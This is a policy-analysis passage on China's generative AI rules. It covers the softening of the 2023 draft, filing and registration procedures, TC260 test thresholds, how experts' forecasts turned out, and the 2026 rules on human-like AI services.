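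A Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its product and serves the public must comply with the Measures, and regulators can punish it directly, according to Duan and colleagues. Such companies were already at risk under the earlier rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that they lacked the necessary licences and had to comply with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, according to Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

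### Example: a public chatbot and an internal tool

Suppose a travel company builds a public chatbot using another company's model through an API, and also gives its staff a tool that summarises contracts.

Under the draft, the travel company and the model supplier are both providers, and both are responsible for the chatbot's content. The travel company must submit a security assessment and file before launch, check users' real names, and must not profile them. It is also responsible for the legality of the training data, which it did not collect and may not be able to see. If the chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that no visa is needed, the answer breaks the rules because it is untrue. The company then has three months to prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods, probably with the supplier's help.

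If Article 2 contains a single condition, the draft does not cover the internal tool. In DigiChina's English translation, Article 2 does cover the tool, and the company would have to argue that offering it to staff does not make the company a "provider" under the later articles.

Under the Interim Measures, both companies are still providers of the chatbot. The wrong visa answer is not a breach in itself if the travel company has taken effective measures to improve accuracy. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop and remove it, correct the problem and report it. The company must also use a model from a lawful source and sign agreements with registered users. The Deep Synthesis Provisions still require identity checks and labels.

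If the chatbot has public opinion or social mobilisation capacity, the company also needs to file or register. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since created a separate procedure for companies in this position, which its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes. A company registers with the local CAC office if its app directly uses a model that has already completed filing. Otherwise, it files with the national CAC. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered. The travel company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. If the supplier's model has not completed filing, the company cannot register this way.

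The Measures do not apply to the internal tool as long as only staff use it, although the Personal Information Protection Law applies to any personal data in the contracts. If the company lets customers upload their own contracts, the tool becomes a service to the public and the Measures also apply.

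## Why the measures were softened and how the 2023 forecasts turned out

Researchers outside the Chinese government have to infer why the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) softened the April draft. They can look at what scholars and companies said at the time, which agencies signed the final text, and the state of China's economy and AI industry in 2023.

### Explanations for the softer text

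The best evidence on why the measures were softened concerns public debate. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describes unprecedented pushback from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and the final text reflected many of these changes. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, from MERICS, a German think tank on China, also reports that Chinese experts wanted major revisions to the clauses on the truth and accuracy of training data.

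The evidence for corporate lobbying is weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the search company Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. But the newspaper article the paper cites is dated 16 March 2023, almost four weeks before the draft came out, so it cannot be evidence of lobbying over the draft. Baidu did have a clear interest, because it had just released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot.

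Officials also had economic reasons to listen. China's growth in 2022 was its second-lowest in at least forty years, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Zhang (2024) adds that the government's earlier campaign against technology companies had cut their market value by more than a trillion US dollars. She reads the Interim Measures mainly as a signal to investors that the state wanted AI to grow, and thinks they offer the public little protection. The weak economy helps explain why the CAC softened the measures overall, but not why it added duties to report illegal content.

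MERICS gives more weight to competition with the United States. US export controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the CAC had rarely regulated a field with so much geopolitical rivalry. The controls had a modest effect at first, but nobody knew that in early 2023. MERICS considers the exemption for industrial and other non-public uses the most important change. This part of its argument is weaker if the draft already covered only services to the public, as the draft's Chinese wording suggests.

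The last explanation is that other agencies forced the CAC to compromise. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed the Interim Measures second, ahead of five other agencies, and the order of signatures partly reflects influence. Angela Zhang infers from the outcome that the final text "appears" to be the result of intense negotiations. The number of signatures is weak evidence by itself, because the CAC also issued the drafts on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone and the final texts with other agencies (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). However, the NDRC's signature was new.

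The CAC approved the Interim Measures at a meeting on 23 May 2023, about seven weeks before they were published. Without the text approved in May, outsiders cannot tell from these dates how much the other agencies changed the measures, if at all, or whether they did so before or after the meeting.

Some of the changes may have just fixed flaws in the April draft, which Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls a "makeshift effort" to assert control over the output of language models. The critics probably influenced which clauses changed, because they had singled some of them out, while the economy and the competition made the CAC more willing to accept their criticism.

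### Sheehan on vertical regulation

In DigiChina's April 2023 forum, Sheehan discussed why the CAC needed a new text only months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. He called China's approach "vertical" because each regulation targets one application of AI or a group of them. The European Union's AI Act is more "horizontal" and covers most applications. Vertical rules can be tailored to a specific problem, but regulators have to write new ones whenever the technology or its use changes, which Sheehan compared to playing whack-a-mole.

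His example was the April draft, which covered almost the same technology as the deep synthesis rules, except that its list of outputs had "code" instead of "virtual scenes". The earlier rules mentioned text, but their drafters were mainly thinking of deepfakes. Then ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies raced to build competitors, and the CAC rushed out rules better suited to chatbots.

Sheehan also saw an advantage in this history, because the CAC could write the draft quickly using its experience and reusable tools, above all algorithm filing. He concluded that a vertical approach needs constant upkeep but can become faster and more sophisticated with each round, and that other governments could learn from it.

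The revision supports his argument about procedures better than his argument about speed. The filing requirement stayed, with a narrower scope, while the CAC had to rewrite the new duties on accuracy and training data within three months. Existing tools helped the CAC publish quickly, but it still had to work out what a chatbot company could reasonably do.

### The August 2023 forum

A horizontal AI law seemed possible that summer, as the State Council had announced that it would work towards an AI law and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published their own draft. In DigiChina's forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Qiheng Chen used the scholars' draft to point out a weakness in the Interim Measures: they put model developers ("upstream") and the companies that build on their models ("downstream") in one category, service providers.

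The scholars' draft separated service providers from model developers. A travel company with a chatbot built on another company's model would have most of the duties, because it markets the service. The model's developer would have to help it explain the algorithm and evaluate risks, and could not refuse by citing a contract or business secrets. Chen considered this major progress, but objected that the draft did not treat open-source models differently, since their developers may be researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work.

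The other contributors focused on how the law would operate. Companies would need a permit for activities on a "negative list" and only a filing for others. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both noted that everything would depend on what the list contained, which the draft did not specify. Shi also doubted that a proposed National AI Office could coordinate regulators unless it had real powers and existing agencies gave up some of theirs. Hunter Dorwart warned that new filings and assessments could overlap with those required by data protection law.

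The CAC later introduced a registration procedure for apps built on filed models. This makes it easier to launch a service, but it does not resolve the issue Chen raised about responsibility, because both companies are still providers.

### How general duties became tests

The Interim Measures require "effective measures" without specifying how much is enough. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, filled part of that gap. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) tells companies to assess themselves against its requirements when they file, and to submit the report. A national version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it supports filing, so companies that need to file have good reason to follow it.

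The main tests are numerical:

- **Training data:** A provider samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. It samples again after collection and must filter all the data before training.
- **Outputs:** At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The test uses the model's raw output, before any other processing.
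- **Test questions:** Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions.
- **Refusals:** The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. The 2024 document set the pass marks at refusing at least 95% of the questions the model should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

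In a sample of 1,000 answers, a model could therefore produce 100 that contain a listed risk and still pass. The risks include algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information as well as political content. Because refusals are limited, a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all questions on sensitive subjects.

The standard also partly defines "accuracy", which Kimball Chen had found undefined in the April draft. Providers must use technical measures to reduce errors and to make content fit both the user's intent and "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The standard sets no pass mark for this, and "mainstream perception" is an odd test of truth in a country where the state controls much of the media.

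Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped write both the 2024 and 2025 versions of the tests that companies have to pass, and the AI developer DeepSeek contributed to the 2025 version. One of the main drafters of both was Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who welcomed the softer Interim Measures, arguing that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An early version would have required a blacklist of data sources, but later drafts dropped it, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. The 2024 document still prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 chapter on training data has no such clause, though the limit on illegal content would exclude much of the same material.

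It is unclear how strictly companies follow these rules. The introduction to the English translation of the 2025 standard questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when competition is fierce and companies update their models so quickly.

Many services have reached the market despite the filing requirement. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. By the end of October 2026, the CAC's total had passed 1,200. These figures include only successful applications, so they leave out companies that failed or gave up.

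### Toner's forecast about training data

Helen Toner expected the April draft's data rules to leave Chinese developers short of training data and struggling to keep pace with foreign competitors. Less than two years later, DeepSeek released R1, a model with performance comparable to that of the most advanced American models. R1 does not show whether Toner was right, because she was writing about the draft's duty to "ensure" the quality of training data, which the CAC dropped before it took effect.

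The example counts against a broader claim that any Chinese data rules would keep developers from reaching the frontier. The rules that took effect are much easier to meet. Developers can check samples of a source instead of guaranteeing every document, and they can use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

Data may still be a constraint. Chen He, a data compliance manager whose article ChinAI translated, wrote that high-quality training data was already scarce and that user feedback was important for improving models. But chips were the more visible problem in 2025, when a shortage of advanced chips was reportedly a possible cause of delay to R1's successor.

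### Haluza and Creemers on industrial uses

Zac Haluza predicted that much research and development would go into regulatory "safe zones", such as industrial, administrative and IT tools. He thought generative AI could also boost China's weak market for business software. Rogier Creemers expected services to become more specialised and attract fewer headlines, partly because of regulation and partly because industrial policy favoured links with existing products. Baidu had announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods, and Creemers noted that people do not usually ask a car or toaster for political opinions. He also expected generative AI to be used in rural healthcare and education.

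Much of this happened. In July 2023 Huawei launched models for industrial problems such as faults in rail freight carriages. The government later promoted AI throughout the economy under the slogan "AI+", and by 2025 doctors were using DeepSeek's models to help plan treatment and hotel groups were using them for customer service. Liaoning province planned an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. It is hard to say how much of this came from companies avoiding the CAC's rules, since the state also offered political and financial support.

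Creemers was less accurate about headlines and consumer services. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention, and companion chatbots became common enough for the CAC to write separate rules for them. But companies then retreated from this market. Maynard (2026), in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, reports that Tencent removed companion chatbots from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, and that ByteDance and Alibaba scheduled theirs for removal from Doubao and Qianwen on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. The Chinese word for these chatbots, 智能体, also means "agents", so a literal translation could suggest that the companies had abandoned AI agents.

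### Triolo and Huang on the cost of political control

Paul Triolo thought that keyword censorship would not work for generative AI, because users can ask anything and get a new answer each time. Companies would have to align models politically through their training data, human feedback and restrictions on sensitive topics. If they went too far, the answers would become predictable and dull. He also doubted that the CAC had the technical capacity to evaluate algorithms. Seaton Huang expected companies to need more staff or specialised software, and was unsure whether their products could be as profitable and exciting as those elsewhere.

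Both were right that control would mean extra work. Scott Singer said in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. California's law requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. CAC teams have also audited how Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions. Keywords are still used, alongside classification models and human checks.

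Triolo's fear that chatbots would give dull answers has proved harder to test. The limit on refusals suggests that regulators took the problem seriously, and R1 performed strongly despite political control. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that officials may also have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a post can spread to millions. The CAC has had the capacity to process more than a thousand filings, but this does not show how well it evaluates the models.

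Political controls on Chinese models also disadvantage some users, including those abroad. The Jamestown Foundation describes how these controls can stay in a model after a foreign developer adapts it. Some companies that deployed a DeepSeek model tried to remove its bias towards the Communist Party, not always successfully, and others did not try.

Huang's doubt about profitability remains reasonable. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and many AI applications struggled to make quick profits. Regulation was only one possible cause, alongside slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty.

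### Legislation since 2023

China still regulates AI mainly through separate rules for separate uses. The government delayed its plans for a general AI law and chose to add to its existing rules instead. DigiChina had warned in August 2023 that such projects can stall, noting that scholars drafted a personal information law in 2005 but China had none in force until 2021. In October 2025 the legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article supports research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical standards and better monitoring of risks, but it is far from a general AI law.

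The newest major set of rules covers human-like AI services. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Chinese standards body listed addiction to and dependence on such products among the risks of AI in September 2025, and the draft rules responded to those concerns. The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July.

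The rules apply to services that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and after two hours of use they must remind users how long they have been using the service. The rules do not cover customer service, work assistants or education if these do not involve such interaction, which gives companies an explicit version of Haluza's safe zones.

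The measures are also a good test of Sheehan's argument. They reuse algorithm filing, security assessments and labelling, and the CAC finished them in less than four months. But Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they supplement the earlier rules. A companion app may therefore also have to comply with the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Sarah Zhao (2026), a lawyer, describes separate new rules on AI ethics and AI agents, so the number of overlapping rules is still growing.

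The draft on human-like services was also softened in some places and tightened in others. It required providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations. The final text requires this only for sensitive personal information in those conversations, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). Ding had predicted that companies would resist the original clause. He also expected the CAC to weaken the requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values", but the requirement stayed.

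The CAC had cut fines from both earlier sets of rules before issuing them, but the final rules on human-like services added fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The draft had relied mainly on warnings and orders to correct violations.
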